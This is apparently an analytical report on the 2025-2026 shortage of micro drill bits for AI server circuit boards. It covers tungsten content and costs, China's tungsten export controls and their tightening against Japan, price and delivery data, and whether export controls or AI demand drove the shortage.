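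Japanese rod makers have the powder technology and customers' approval, but Japan has no significant tungsten mine and has relied heavily on China for the metal. When China tightened its export controls on Japan, the rod makers ran short of raw material, and Chinese bit makers then had trouble getting Japanese rods.

凤凰网 reported that Chinese bit makers have been saving their imported rods for the narrowest bits and coating more of their other bits to make them last longer. Dtech said in July that its rod orders were unaffected so far because it was a long-standing customer, and that it was building up suppliers in China.

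Chinese rod makers are more confident than Jia, who sees good progress but still a gap in the finest sizes. Xiamen Tungsten, for example, said its carbide met bit makers' needs in both performance and capacity. Customer testing is better evidence of their progress than such statements. By July 2026, another company, Xinrui, had begun delivering rods for 0.25 mm bits in volume, but customers were still testing its rods for 0.2 mm bits. The near-monopoly that 凤凰网 described begins just below 0.2 mm.

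Neither Japan nor China can quickly do without the other, but China is probably in the easier position over several years. It has the ore and is working on a manufacturing problem that other companies have already solved. Japan cannot create ore deposits, though it can recycle scrap and buy tungsten elsewhere.

### From rod to finished bit

A toolmaker can grind the whole bit from one piece of carbide or, to save carbide, weld a short carbide rod to a steel shank, as Dtech does for some of its products. The standard shank is 3.175 mm (an eighth of an inch) in diameter, whatever the size of the hole, because it has to fit the drilling machine.

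Diamond wheels then grind the front of the carbide down to its final width, cut the two flutes and sharpen the tip. Grinding the end of a 1.5 mm rod down to 0.2 mm leaves less than 2% of its original cross-section, even before the wheels cut the flutes. The machine has to do this without snapping the bit or letting it wobble. Dtech measures its bits by camera during production and keeps their dimensions to within 0.002 mm. It also builds about 95% of its production equipment itself, so it depends less on outside suppliers of grinding machines when it expands.

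Some bits then go to a vacuum chamber for coating. Some methods vaporise a hard material, such as a metal nitride or diamond-like carbon, from a solid source and deposit it on the bit. True diamond grows from a hot gas that contains carbon. Cobalt at the bit's surface turns the carbon into graphite instead, so the maker has to etch the cobalt away first. This etching weakened the 0.125 mm bits in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

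Dtech sold 29.2% of the world's circuit board drill bits in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2024, according to figures on the Hong Kong financial site etnet (2026). 价值目录 puts Dtech and Jinzhou's combined share at 49.9% for 2024. If both sources measure share the same way, Jinzhou had about 23% that year.

Frost & Sullivan estimates that the five largest makers accounted for 75.3% of the bits sold in 2024. The market research company LP Information puts the top five's share at over 83% and names them as Union Tool, Dtech, Jinzhou, Topoint and T.C.T. Group. It doesn't give a share for each company or explain what it counted. The higher figure could be a share of sales value, which would favour companies with expensive products. Frost & Sullivan's estimate leaves about 25% for the other three of the top five, including Union Tool and Topoint. These three may matter more for AI boards than their share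 suggests, because a cheap 0.4 mm bit counts as much as a coated 0.15 mm bit in these figures.

Jinzhou has a raw-material advantage over its rivals because its parent company, China Tungsten and Hightech, owns every stage from the mine to the bit. Even so, the parent did not yet have the best rods. In July it was still working with universities on rods for bits at least 35 times as long as they are wide.

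### How much tungsten is in a bit

The weight of tungsten in a bit follows from the size of the carbide blank. Carbide with 8% cobalt weighs about 14.5 grams per cubic centimetre, and about 86% of that is tungsten. For a blank with diameter D and length L in millimetres,

tungsten in grams ≈ 0.0125 × (π/4) × D² × L

A solid carbide bit in the common size needs a blank 3.175 mm in diameter and 38.1 mm long, which contains about 3.8 grams of tungsten. Roughly 3 grams remain after grinding, almost all in the shank. If the part that drills the hole is 0.2 mm in diameter and 6 mm long, it contains less than 3 milligrams.

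A bit with a steel shank needs far less tungsten. If its carbide blank is 1.5 mm wide and 12 mm long, it contains about 0.27 grams. These dimensions are assumed, and the result depends heavily on them. A blank 2 mm wide and 15 mm long would contain about 0.6 grams.

Steel shanks seem to be the norm, at least at Dtech. The company used 354 million yuan of raw materials in the first half of 2025, according to Guangdong Dtech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), and sold 559 million cutting tools. That is at most 0.63 yuan of materials per tool, since some may have gone into its other products. The tungsten in a solid carbide blank would have cost at least 1.1 yuan at the time, so most of Dtech's tools cannot have been solid carbide.

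Drill bits use very little of the world's tungsten. Debon Securities put total 2025 demand at 3.53 billion bits. At 0.27 grams each, they would need about 950 tonnes of tungsten, or 1.1% of what the world mined that year. The 0.8 billion bits that brokers expect AI servers to use in 2026 would need a little over 200 tonnes.

Mines outside China produce nearly 20 times as much tungsten as all these bits contain. The bit industry's problem is therefore more a shortage of tungsten in the right form, at refiners or rod makers that can use it, than a shortage of ore. Makers of car parts, oilfield tools and weapons also want that tungsten.

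### How far tungsten explains the price

One mtu contains 7.93 kilograms of tungsten. Saloum gives APT prices in Rotterdam of $331 per mtu at the start of 2025 and $675 at the end, and by the second quarter of 2026 the price outside China was about $3,000. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, the tungsten in each blank would cost:

| APT price per mtu | Solid carbide bit (3.8 g) | Bit with steel shank (0.27 g) |
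|---|---:|---:|
| $331, start of 2025 | 1.1 yuan | 0.08 yuan |
| $675, end of 2025 | 2.3 yuan | 0.16 yuan |
| $3,000, second quarter of 2026 | 10 yuan | 0.7 yuan |

Dtech's cutting tools sold for an average of 1.33 yuan in the first half of 2025. For a steel-shank bit at that price, the rise from $331 to $3,000 adds about 0.6 yuan, which would justify a price increase of just under 50%. If the price doubled, more than half of the increase would need another explanation. For a solid carbide bit, tungsten adds about 9 yuan, so the price might have to rise several-fold just to cover the metal. Reports that "drill bit prices" have tripled or quadrupled are therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which type of bit they cover.

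The table leaves out some costs. Powder and rod makers lose some tungsten in processing and charge for their work, and they can charge much more than the metal is worth when the finest rods are scarce. Toolmakers recover some money by selling scrap. Dtech earned 105 million yuan from scrap in the first half of 2026, up from 1.2 million a year earlier. Higher tungsten prices alone can't explain that rise, so Dtech probably sold much more scrap as well. Chinese toolmakers also pay less than the $3,000 price implies when they buy rods made in China. Tungsten powder there cost nearly 90% more in late June than at the start of 2026, 凤凰网 reported, while the price outside China had risen more than fourfold since the end of 2025.

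Dtech's results are consistent with tungsten being only one cause of the shortage. Its revenue rose by 937 million yuan between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its cost of goods sold, which includes wages and power as well as materials, rose by 304 million. The other two-thirds of the extra revenue was gross profit, which rose from 38% to 53% of sales. Dtech's margin would not have grown this much if it had only passed on the higher cost of its carbide.

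Some of that margin may be temporary. Guangdong Dtech usually holds less than three months' stock of metal, so early in the year it was probably still selling bits made from cheaper rods. It also sold more narrow and coated bits, which earn more. But the company more than doubled its inventories in those six months, to 1.25 billion yuan, and any rods it bought near the peak will raise its costs later.

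## How China's tungsten export controls work

Since 4 February 2025, Chinese companies have needed a licence from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to export certain tungsten products to any country. In January 2026, China added a much stricter rule for exports to Japan. Neither rule names carbide rods or drill bits, so both affect foreign bit makers mainly through their supply of raw material.

### What needs a licence

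China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and customs service issued the first rule as Announcement No. 10 of 2025, which also covers tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. The tungsten items it controls are ammonium paratungstate (APT), tungsten oxides, tungsten carbide, large pieces of solid tungsten, some very dense tungsten alloys, and technology for making several of these products.

| Link in the chain | On the 2025 list? |
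|---|---|
| Ore and concentrate | No |
| APT and tungsten oxide | Yes |
| Tungsten carbide powder | Yes |
| Carbide rod | No |
| Finished drill bit | No |

The "tungsten carbide" entry does not appear to cover carbide rods, because the tariff code beside it is for the chemical compound. Customs services classify carbide rods as tool parts and drill bits as tools, under other codes. The codes are only for reference, however, so an official could in principle read the entry more broadly. The entry for solid tungsten does not cover rods either. It applies only to metal and alloys with at least 97% tungsten, or 80% if the rest is copper or silver, in pieces large enough to yield something like a cylinder 120 mm wide and 50 mm long. A drill rod is about 86% tungsten and a few millimetres wide.

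A Chinese company can therefore sell finished bits to a board maker in Taiwan without a licence under this rule, but it needs one to sell carbide powder to a rod maker in Japan.

To get a licence, the Chinese exporter sends MOFCOM the sales contract, a technical description of the goods and a document stating who will use them and for what. The foreign buyer cannot apply, so it depends on its supplier to do so. MOFCOM should normally decide within 45 working days (about nine weeks) of starting its review, according to an April 2026 report by the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), a government agency. Some exporters can get a general licence, which allows repeated shipments to named customers for up to three years.

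Under a licence requirement, unlike a ban, goods can leave China legally once MOFCOM approves the export. For a buyer with little stock, a slow approval can still be as bad as a refusal. Customs statistics do not distinguish delays from refusals. If exports of a product fall to zero, MOFCOM may have refused the applications or not yet decided on them, or suppliers may have stopped applying.

### Limits on mining and on who can export

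China also limits how much tungsten its mines produce. The Ministry of Natural Resources sets a quota for concentrate in two batches each year and divides it among the provinces. The first batch for 2026 was about 60,000 tonnes, 2,000 more than in 2025, according to *China's first batch tungsten mining quotas edged up* (2026), an analysis by the data company Shanghai Metals Market. At the standard grade, that much concentrate contains about 31,000 tonnes of tungsten. If the second batch is about as large, the year's quotas will allow about 62,000 tonnes of tungsten, a little less than the 67,000 tonnes that the US Geological Survey estimates China mined in 2025.

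Although the quota rose, production fell. The mines that SMM tracks produced about 17% less concentrate in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, and SMM expected a drop of roughly 10% for the whole year. It attributes this partly to a crackdown on illegal mines and on legal ones that exceed their quotas. Illegal and over-quota mining had once provided 10 to 30% of supply. Most legal mines were already close to full capacity, and their ore was getting poorer. Stricter enforcement therefore seems to have reduced supply more than the quotas did.

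China has replaced much of the lost ore with imports. It imported about 25,000 tonnes of concentrate in the first eight months of 2026, more than twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to SMM's *China’s Shifting Tungsten Trade Landscape* (2026). Refiners in other countries might otherwise have bought some of this. But almost three-quarters of August's imports came from Myanmar and Mozambique, mostly as low-grade ore mixed with other metals, which is harder to process.

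China allows only companies on an approved list to export tungsten, a system it calls state trading. The Ministry of Commerce's *Application Requirements and Procedures for State-Trading Enterprises’ Exports of Tungsten, Antimony, and Silver* (2025) gives the purpose as protecting resources and the environment and strengthening the management of rare-metal exports. The conditions for first-time applicants exclude most small companies. According to The Deep Dive's *Silver Exports Face Stricter China State Trading*, an applicant must have supplied an average of at least 2,000 tonnes for export in the previous three years, measured as ammonium paratungstate (APT), and must have a bank credit line of at least 200 million yuan.

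JurisHour's *China Permits 44 Companies To Export Silver For 2026–27* reported that MOFCOM approved 15 tungsten exporters for 2026 and 2027, the same number as in 2025. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Commerce publishes the audit results of state-owned trading enterprises* (2025) lists 16 applicants, so MOFCOM turned away very few. The system makes exports easier to supervise, but it does not explain why exports fell in 2026, because the number of approved exporters did not change.

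### The stricter rule for Japan

MOFCOM issued the rule for Japan on 6 January 2026, and it took effect the same day. Lawyers at the Japanese firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune trace the rule to a remark by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. On 7 November 2025 she suggested that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

China now prohibits exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for Japanese military uses, and to anyone else whose use "could contribute to enhancing Japan's military capabilities" (MOFCOM, 2026). Dual-use items are goods with civilian and military uses that companies can export only under government control. They include the tungsten products on the 2025 list.

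JETRO notes that the measure does not ban all dual-use exports to Japan. A Japanese company that makes tools for car factories can still buy Chinese carbide if its supplier gets a licence. But by March 2026, MOFCOM had not defined a military user or explained what contributes to military capabilities. JETRO warns that the wording could cover material a company uses to make a military product, even if none of it ends up in the product. A carbide tool that cuts parts for both airliners and fighter jets might be covered.

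China's 2024 ban on dual-use exports to American military users did not include the clause about other users who contribute to military strength. In *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026), the law firm GvW identifies this clause as the main difference between that ban and the one on Japan. Both bans also apply to resale, so a trader in South Korea who passes Chinese carbide powder to a prohibited Japanese user would be breaking Chinese law. According to JETRO, the resale clause for Japan covers goods that originate in China, but not foreign products that contain Chinese material.

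On 24 February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese companies and organisations on a control list, which stops nearly all dual-use exports to them, and another 20 on a watch list. A supplier to a company on the watch list must apply separately for each export, provide a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods will not help Japan's military. The 45-day limit does not apply to these reviews. The watch list includes Mitsubishi Materials, one of Japan's biggest tungsten processors, according to a news item published with Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In late June MOFCOM (2026) added 20 more to the control list, and Thomson Reuters reported another 20 on the watch list.

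Although the rule was aimed at military use, it soon affected ordinary trade. By 20 January, the law firm Nishimura & Asahi was warning clients about press reports that Chinese suppliers had said they might halt shipments to Japanese importers. Suppliers had good reason to be cautious, because an exporter who misjudges a customer can face legal action, and the undefined terms make customers hard to judge.

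The export controls reached micro drill bits through suppliers such as Sumitomo Electric, one of the Japanese companies that make nearly all the rods for the narrowest bits. In May its president, Osamu Inoue, confirmed that its purchases of Chinese tungsten had stopped completely, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, which cited the Japanese agency Kyodo. China had provided about 30% of the raw material for the company's tools. Its output of drill rods did not necessarily fall by as much, because it could use more scrap, buy from the United States, or save its tungsten for the products that earn the most, which may well include fine rods.

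### What the trade figures show

Chinese exports to Japan of the main materials for making carbide nearly stopped in 2026.

| Product | Exports from China to Japan in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tungstates (which include APT), tungstic acid and tungsten oxide | None from January to May |
| Tungsten carbide | None from February to July; some in August |
| Unwrought tungsten metal | 94.7% lower in August than a year earlier |

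The first row comes from The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures Takaichi with Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, which reports a Bloomberg analysis of customs data. News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* reports the six consecutive months without tungsten carbide, and China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) reports the fall in unwrought metal.

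Chinese APT exports to Japan may have begun falling well before the 2026 rule for Japan. One set of figures shows a 77% drop, from 688 tonnes in 2024 to 158 tonnes in 2025, though it is unclear who compiled them. If the figures are right, most of the decline happened under the licence requirement that applies to every country, and the 2026 rule ended the remaining exports.

Japan still received some Chinese tungsten in the first half of 2026. According to *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), a June Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the restrictions fell "well short of a blanket ban" and refined tungsten metal was still arriving in smaller amounts. Ma cites a Nikkei Asia report that Japan's tungsten imports from China in April were half the monthly average for 2025. By August, even imports of unwrought metal had almost stopped.

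China's tungsten carbide exports to all countries partly recovered in August, rising to 303 tonnes from about 109 tonnes in July. SMM attributes the increase to MOFCOM's approval of some orders for Japan. Most of the carbide for Japan was high-end powder, which makers of fine drill rods need, though it is unclear who bought it. SMM expected approvals to remain strict.

China's total tungsten exports fell much less than its exports to Japan. It exported about 9,100 tonnes of tungsten products in the first eight months of 2026, 16% less than a year earlier. The mix changed more than the total. APT exports to all countries were zero in August, while exports of tungsten bars, rods and other shapes were more than three times as high as a year earlier. (These are mostly products of tungsten metal, not the carbide rods used for drill bits.)

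South Korea still received Chinese tungsten. *Targeted cut* (Heinlein, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, describes the country's supplies as unaffected, and South Korea was among the buyers of Chinese tungsten carbide in August. But China exported no APT that month, so Korean companies that needed it had to buy it elsewhere or use their stocks.

It is less clear how much Chinese tungsten reaches Taiwan, the United States and Europe. All three face the 2025 licence requirement, and China has restricted some customers in each. It put Taiwanese organisations on its control list before any Japanese ones. In June 2026 MOFCOM barred dual-use exports to 10 American companies, as Sadden (2026) reported for S&P Global. A month later MOFCOM (2026) listed 14 entities in the European Union in response to EU sanctions on Chinese companies. These measures could seriously affect the companies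 listed, but they are much narrower than the restrictions on Japan. The November reports about drill bits treated Japan, Taiwan, the United States and Europe as if the same restriction had hit them all, although Japan's position was clearly worse.

### Tungsten hexafluoride

The same controls caused alarm about tungsten hexafluoride, a gas used in chipmaking. In June Ma relayed a South Korean report that two Japanese producers planned to suspend production in July because they were running out of stock. The price had tripled in a year. Heinlein treated the suspensions as certain and estimated that they would remove about a quarter of world supply. But on 13 July Bazilian and colleagues wrote that the gas was still available.

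Part of the explanation may be that China restricts the raw material more than the gas. SMM classes tungsten hexafluoride as outside the dual-use controls and reports that Chinese exports of the gas rose 44% in the first eight months of 2026. Chip factories may have replaced some Japanese gas with Chinese gas, or used up their stocks. It is unclear whether the Japanese plants actually stopped.

Drill bits are similar in that China can restrict carbide powder and still export finished bits, though the narrowest ones depend on Japanese rods.

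### Why China restricts tungsten

In February 2025 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the new licence requirement was common international practice and that it served national security and the effort to stop the spread of dangerous weapons (Beijing Review, 2025). Tungsten does have military uses, including armour-piercing ammunition and missile parts. But China announced the requirement on the day an additional 10% US tariff on Chinese goods took effect, which suggests that retaliation was at least part of the reason.

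China has been more open about its political reasons for the rule on exports to Japan. When MOFCOM explained the rule, it called Takaichi's remarks gross interference in China's internal affairs. In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the aim was to contain Japan's "remilitarization" and its alleged attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, according to CCPIT's *China bans dual-use exports to Japan to halt remilitarization, FM says* (2026).

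Japan protested within hours of the January announcement. According to Seed Daily, Masaaki Kanai, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told the Chinese embassy that the measures departed significantly from international practice and demanded their withdrawal. The United States reportedly asked China in June to resume exports to Japan. Heinlein writes that Beijing quickly rejected the request. Lin was less direct in public, restating the ban and referring specific questions to the "competent authorities".

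Many outside analysts see the controls as a way to pressure other governments. According to 观察者网, Toru Okabe, a specialist in critical metals at the University of Tokyo, told Nikkei Asia that China was using its control of these metals for deterrence and as a bargaining chip with Western countries. Heinlein calls the restrictions on Japan economic coercion and points to the continued supplies to South Korea. Bloomberg's reporters thought China had chosen restrictions severe enough to hurt Japan but not to provoke the United States.

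The way China has applied its rule on exports to Japan supports this view. If military use were the only concern, MOFCOM could refuse licences for weapons makers and approve them for companies that make car parts. That concern alone hardly explains several months without any APT or carbide exports to Japan, unless Chinese suppliers had become too nervous to apply. South Korea also has a large arms industry, yet it continued to receive Chinese carbide.

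China exported no APT to any country in August, which pressure on Japan does not explain. SMM describes a policy of preventing tungsten from leaving China as cheap raw material and shifting exports towards more heavily processed goods. A source at a Japanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that China would strengthen its dominance if it also exported more cheap carbide tools. But in August China exported 15% fewer carbide blades for metalworking than a year earlier. The controls still favour Chinese toolmakers, intentionally or not, because foreign rivals have to find their tungsten elsewhere.

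### What the US–China truce changed

The United States and China agreed to a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Readers could easily take this to include tungsten.

The specific commitments were narrower, with China agreeing to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, as Fortune (2025) reported. The White House took this to mean the removal of controls dating from April 2025 and October 2022. Tungsten was not on the list, and its controls dated from February 2025.

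China suspended a set of controls it announced in October 2025, including some on superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It also suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Bit makers grind carbide with diamond wheels and coat some bits with diamond, so the suspensions may have helped them a little. The suspensions did not make carbide powder easier to export.

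After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said that China would address American concerns about shortages of critical minerals (S&P Global, 2026). The statement named yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium but not tungsten, although China had announced its controls on indium and tungsten together. Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* took the statement as a tacit admission that the Chinese controls would remain.

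China had not publicly confirmed this limited promise when Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, analysed it. Trivium thought the two governments probably disagreed about what it would mean to "address" the concerns. Mining Weekly's *China says rare earth controls lawful, will cooperate with US* (2026) reports that MOFCOM defended its controls as lawful and offered to work on "reasonable" concerns.

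Trump and Xi made no progress on the mineral restrictions when they met in Washington in September, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. On 9 November, China extended its waivers for certain critical minerals until 10 January 2027, AsiaOne reported in *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Export controls were still in dispute when the leaders met in Shenzhen ten days later, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

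On 24 November MOFCOM extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Global Times reported that the ban on dual-use exports to American military users remained in force. Tungsten was again not among the named materials, and the truce does not cover Japan. If the suspensions lapse in January, tungsten exporters will still face the same licence requirement.

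## Prices and deliveries since 2025, and what they show about the cause

In 2025, Topoint was warning of a drill bit shortage, but reports of a carbide rod shortage came only in the spring of 2026. That order matters because a lack of tungsten should affect the rods before the bits.

### Tungsten

Ammonium paratungstate (APT) doubled in price outside China in 2025, then more than quadrupled in the first months of 2026.

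| Date | APT price outside China, per metric ton unit (mtu) |
|---|---:|
| Early February 2025 | $330–340 |
| October 2025 | over $600 |
| End of 2025 | $675 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $3,000 |
| 4 September 2026 | $2,900–3,100 |
| 9 October 2026 | $2,700–3,100 |

The first two prices come from Mukherjee and Khan, and the last two from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). SMM's *Global Tungsten Market's Quintuple Dilemma* (2026) describes a sharp rally in April, after which the price stayed at about $3,000 or higher through the summer.

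China Money Network's *China's Tungsten Export Restrictions Impact Global Industry* (2026) and Wood Industry's *Tungsten Supply Tightness Raises Tooling Cost Risks* both give prices of around $3,000 per metric ton, but the correct unit is the mtu. A metric ton of APT contains about 88.5 mtu, so at $3,000 per mtu it costs about $265,000.

Very few buyers were paying the autumn price on the open market. According to SMM's *One Market, Two Prices*, European and American companies had bought almost no APT or tungsten oxide outside long-term contracts for three months. Most European refiners belong to groups that also make powder or tools, and they keep their APT for their own use. The quoted price still matters because mines with long-term contracts to supply Western refiners receive 75–85% of it for the tungsten in their ore.

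Tungsten also became much more expensive inside China. Chinese ore cost 358% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 中财网's summary of brokers' research on China Tungsten and Hightech, the parent of the bit maker Jinzhou. Chinese prices fell from the third quarter. By September, demand in China was weak and APT plants had large stocks.

### Powder, tools and rods

Japanese companies passed on the increase in June 2026, when Mitsubishi Materials more than tripled its powder prices and Sumitomo Electric raised some tool prices by over 60%, according to the South Korean news site iNews24.

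Other Japanese toolmakers raised prices too. Dijet announced increases of up to 60% on some tools and warned that even these might not cover its costs, according to M Report's *Tool Manufacturers Strengthen Supply Chains as Tungsten Prices Surge* (2026). It also decided to stop making some carbide round bars instead of replacing its old equipment. Nissin Tool planned its first price increase in about four years, to take effect when its stock of cheaper material ran out. But Iscar's Japanese arm said its tungsten supply was stable.

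凤凰网 reported on 1 July that Sumitomo was refusing new orders for the rods used to make circuit board drill bits, and that some existing customers were getting smaller or later deliveries, according to unnamed people at companies that buy the rods. Reporters from Cailianshe found that a rumour that spread in China in late June, that Sumitomo would stop supplying the rods in July, was false. Dtech said at the time that its own orders were unaffected because it was a long-standing customer, which fits the buyers' account. New customers, and those that wanted more rods than before, were in a much worse position.

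### Drill bits

Topoint's statements are the longest record of the bit shortage. In August 2025, *Topoint races to meet surging drill bit demand* (Wang and Chen) described explosive growth in demand for advanced circuit boards. That November, the company forecast that supply would stay short through 2026.

Topoint then planned a second price increase, for the first quarter of 2026, and blamed the cost of tungsten carbide. Wang and Kuo reported that this increase would extend from uncoated bits to high-end ones. In March the company was using more than 90% of its capacity and still could not meet demand for its best coated bits. A month later, in *Topoint bond deal signals wider supply risk for global AI hardware makers*, Wang described a global shortage of advanced coated bits and attributed it to thicker boards with more layers.

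The Chinese bit maker Jinzhou was also running its workshops at maximum capacity in March, according to Longgang Government Online's *0.01mm micro-drills from Longgang power AI revolution* (2026), a favourable account from the local government. By July bit makers had almost no stock left, and one person in the industry told Cailianshe that prices had recently risen by 10–20% overall. The increase was over 30% for some products or when supply was particularly tight. A leading bit maker was negotiating further increases with its customers.

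The course of bit prices between July and the November headlines is less clear. 中财网's *中钨高新量价齐升驱动业绩暴增252% PCB钻针扩产打开新空间* (2026), another summary of brokers' research, says that Jinzhou's parent sold more micro drill bits at higher prices in the first nine months of 2026, but it does not give the prices. Delivery times are equally unclear. Topoint was still expanding its factories in Taiwan and China in October, so it evidently did not expect demand to fall soon, but the expansion does not show how many weeks an order would take.

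For prices to have multiplied, as claimed, they would have had to rise much faster than they did in July. Four consecutive increases of 20% would roughly double the price. Some buyers may also have confused a higher price for the same bit with the cost of switching to a better one. A coated bit costs three to five times as much as an ordinary one, according to the August summary on 中财网 that forecast AI servers' demand for bits. If a board maker used to buy only ordinary bits and now buys coated ones for half its supply, at four times the price, its average cost per bit rises to 2.5 times what it was, even if no supplier has raised a price.

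### What each explanation predicts

Export controls and AI demand would both make bits scarce and expensive, but they should leave different traces.

| | If export controls are the cause | If AI demand is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rods run short first, then bits | Bits run short while rods are still available |
| Tungsten prices | Rise much more outside China than inside | Hardly change, because bits use so little tungsten |
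| Types of bit | All carbide tools become scarcer and more expensive | Narrow, long and coated bits run short |
| Chinese bit makers | Have enough material and can meet orders | Run at full capacity and still can't meet orders |

### Which ran short first

The timing suggests that demand caused the original shortage. When Topoint made its forecast in November 2025, APT cost less than a quarter of its price the following spring. China had not yet introduced its stricter rule for Japan, so Topoint could not have been reacting to it. Rods came up as a problem about six months later, when Cailianshe reported on 17 May that a lack of carbide rods might limit bit makers' expansion. It also reported that people in the industry expected bits to stay scarce for two years.

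Topoint could hardly have kept its machines so busy in March if it had been short of rods. The controls could still have had an early effect that nobody reported. China had required export licences since February 2025, and its APT exports to Japan reportedly fell 77% that year, so Japanese rod makers may have been drawing on their stocks.

Topoint raised its prices as tungsten prices were climbing, and it started with uncoated bits. One would expect this if the company was passing on its costs, because carbide makes up a larger share of the cost of an uncoated bit than of a coated one. A company mainly taking advantage of strong demand would probably have started with the coated bits it couldn't make fast enough.

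Tungsten prices were already behaving unusually before the controls. AZoMining's *Western Tungsten Prices Trade at 3.74 Times China's, MetalMiner Finds* (2026) reports that the data company MetalMiner's index of stress in 23 tungsten-related price series passed the company's warning level in May 2024, about 270 days before China announced the licence requirement. This suggests that prices might have risen somewhat without the controls. Still, APT cost only about $335 when the controls began, so whatever the index had detected was very small compared with the price rise that followed.

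### Prices inside and outside China

The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is the clearest sign of the controls. From September 2021 to June 2025, APT cost on average 1.24 times as much in Rotterdam as in China, according to MetalMiner. On 26 October 2026 it cost 3.74 times as much. In an open market, traders would buy APT in China and ship it to Europe until most of the difference disappeared. *Tungsten markets fragmenting as domestic Chinese APT market diverges from exports* (Cao and Patel-Campbell, 2026), written for the price agency Fastmarkets, already described a split in late June.

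Ore prices show a similar gap. On 9 October a mine outside China could expect about $738 per mtu if it sold to China, or $2,320 under a typical long-term contract with a Western refiner. Few mines could get the higher price because, according to SMM, only three or four refiners outside China can turn ore into APT, and their contracts are essentially full. China's controls are so effective partly because other countries have so little refining capacity.

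The unusually wide gap between Chinese and Rotterdam prices accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise in the Rotterdam price of APT since the start of 2025. In early September APT cost about $1,000 per mtu in China and $3,000 in Rotterdam. At the usual ratio of 1.24 to the Chinese price, the Rotterdam price would have been $1,240. The difference is about $1,760, out of a total rise of nearly $2,670.

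This probably overstates the effect of the controls. If Chinese refiners had been free to export, foreign buyers would have bid up the Chinese price, and the two prices would have met somewhere above $1,000. The gap also widened over the summer because Chinese prices fell, not because foreign ones rose.

American defence rules may also have widened the gap. From January 2027 they restrict purchases of some Chinese tungsten, which makes metal from elsewhere more valuable. MetalMiner looked at 11 earlier American procurement measures and found that the premium for non-Chinese APT widened by about 28% in the following year, compared with 7% after randomly chosen dates. The sample is small, and an effect of that size would explain little of a ratio that has tripled.

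The export controls do not explain why tungsten became so expensive in China, since keeping metal in the country should have made it cheaper there. Falling mine output is a more likely cause. Chinese traders had been buying tungsten from American scrap yards since early 2025, according to the Financial Times' *China’s hunt for US tungsten escalates global critical minerals race*. Some offered as much as five times the usual price, according to *China Buys Up U.S. Tungsten, Spiking Prices*, a summary by NAM, an American manufacturers' association. These purchases would have raised prices outside China even if MOFCOM had approved every export licence.

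AI demand for drill bits cannot explain much of the tungsten price in either place. Circuit board drill bits use roughly 1% of the world's mined tungsten, so even doubling their production would have little effect on the market.

### Ordinary and high-end bits

Tools unrelated to AI also became more expensive. Wood Industry cites a May 2026 Reuters report that prices of some tungsten-heavy drill bits in the United States had risen 20–38% in seven months, and that one manufacturer's costs were up 45–50% in a year. These increases are at least as large as the 10–20% that Cailianshe heard about for circuit board bits in July, so a price rise of that size can be explained without AI demand.

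The cost of the metal supports the same conclusion. At Chinese prices, the tungsten in a steel-shank bit containing 0.27 grams of it would have cost about 0.06 yuan at the start of 2025 and about 0.24 yuan in September 2026. This increase equals 13% of the 1.33 yuan that Dtech charged for an average tool in early 2025. But Dtech's margin also rose sharply, so it did more than pass on its costs, and strong demand probably helped it do so.

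Unlike prices, deliveries suggest that the shortage was mostly limited to high-end products. Topoint's shortage was in high-end coated bits. The people Cailianshe interviewed said there were enough rods for circuit board bits, except for some high-end types. By September, SMM was describing demand from ordinary toolmakers as sluggish. A general lack of tungsten would have left far more kinds of bit in short supply.

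Foreign makers of ordinary bits can also avoid China's controls by buying Chinese carbide rods, which the controls do not cover. On 9 October, Chinese rods for export cost about $187.50 per kilogram, nearly 14% less than a month earlier. The tungsten in a kilogram of carbide rod would have cost about $315 at the Rotterdam APT price. (SMM calls the product "tungsten bar" but discusses it alongside carbide. If it is pure tungsten, the metal in it would be worth even more.) A foreign company that can use Chinese rods can therefore buy them for much less than the cost of the APT needed to make its own.

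The narrowest bits are the exception, because nearly all their rods come from Japan, which faces the strictest controls. By July 2026, AI boards needed more of these bits and Japanese companies could not get enough tungsten to make the rods, so either explanation could account for a shortage of them. Which bits were scarce is therefore useful evidence about the cause of the earlier shortage, but not of much help with the later one.

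### Chinese bit makers

Jinzhou's parent company owns tungsten mines and makes its own carbide, so Jinzhou should have been among the last companies to suffer from Chinese export controls. Yet it was running at full capacity in March. The parent made 500 million tools for the electronics industry in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, and Jinzhou's profit rose much faster.

Prices rise both when supply falls and when demand rises, but companies usually sell less in the first case and more in the second. Jinzhou and its parent sold more at higher prices, which suggests that demand was the main cause. China's tungsten exports fell while the price outside China rose, which fits a drop in supply.

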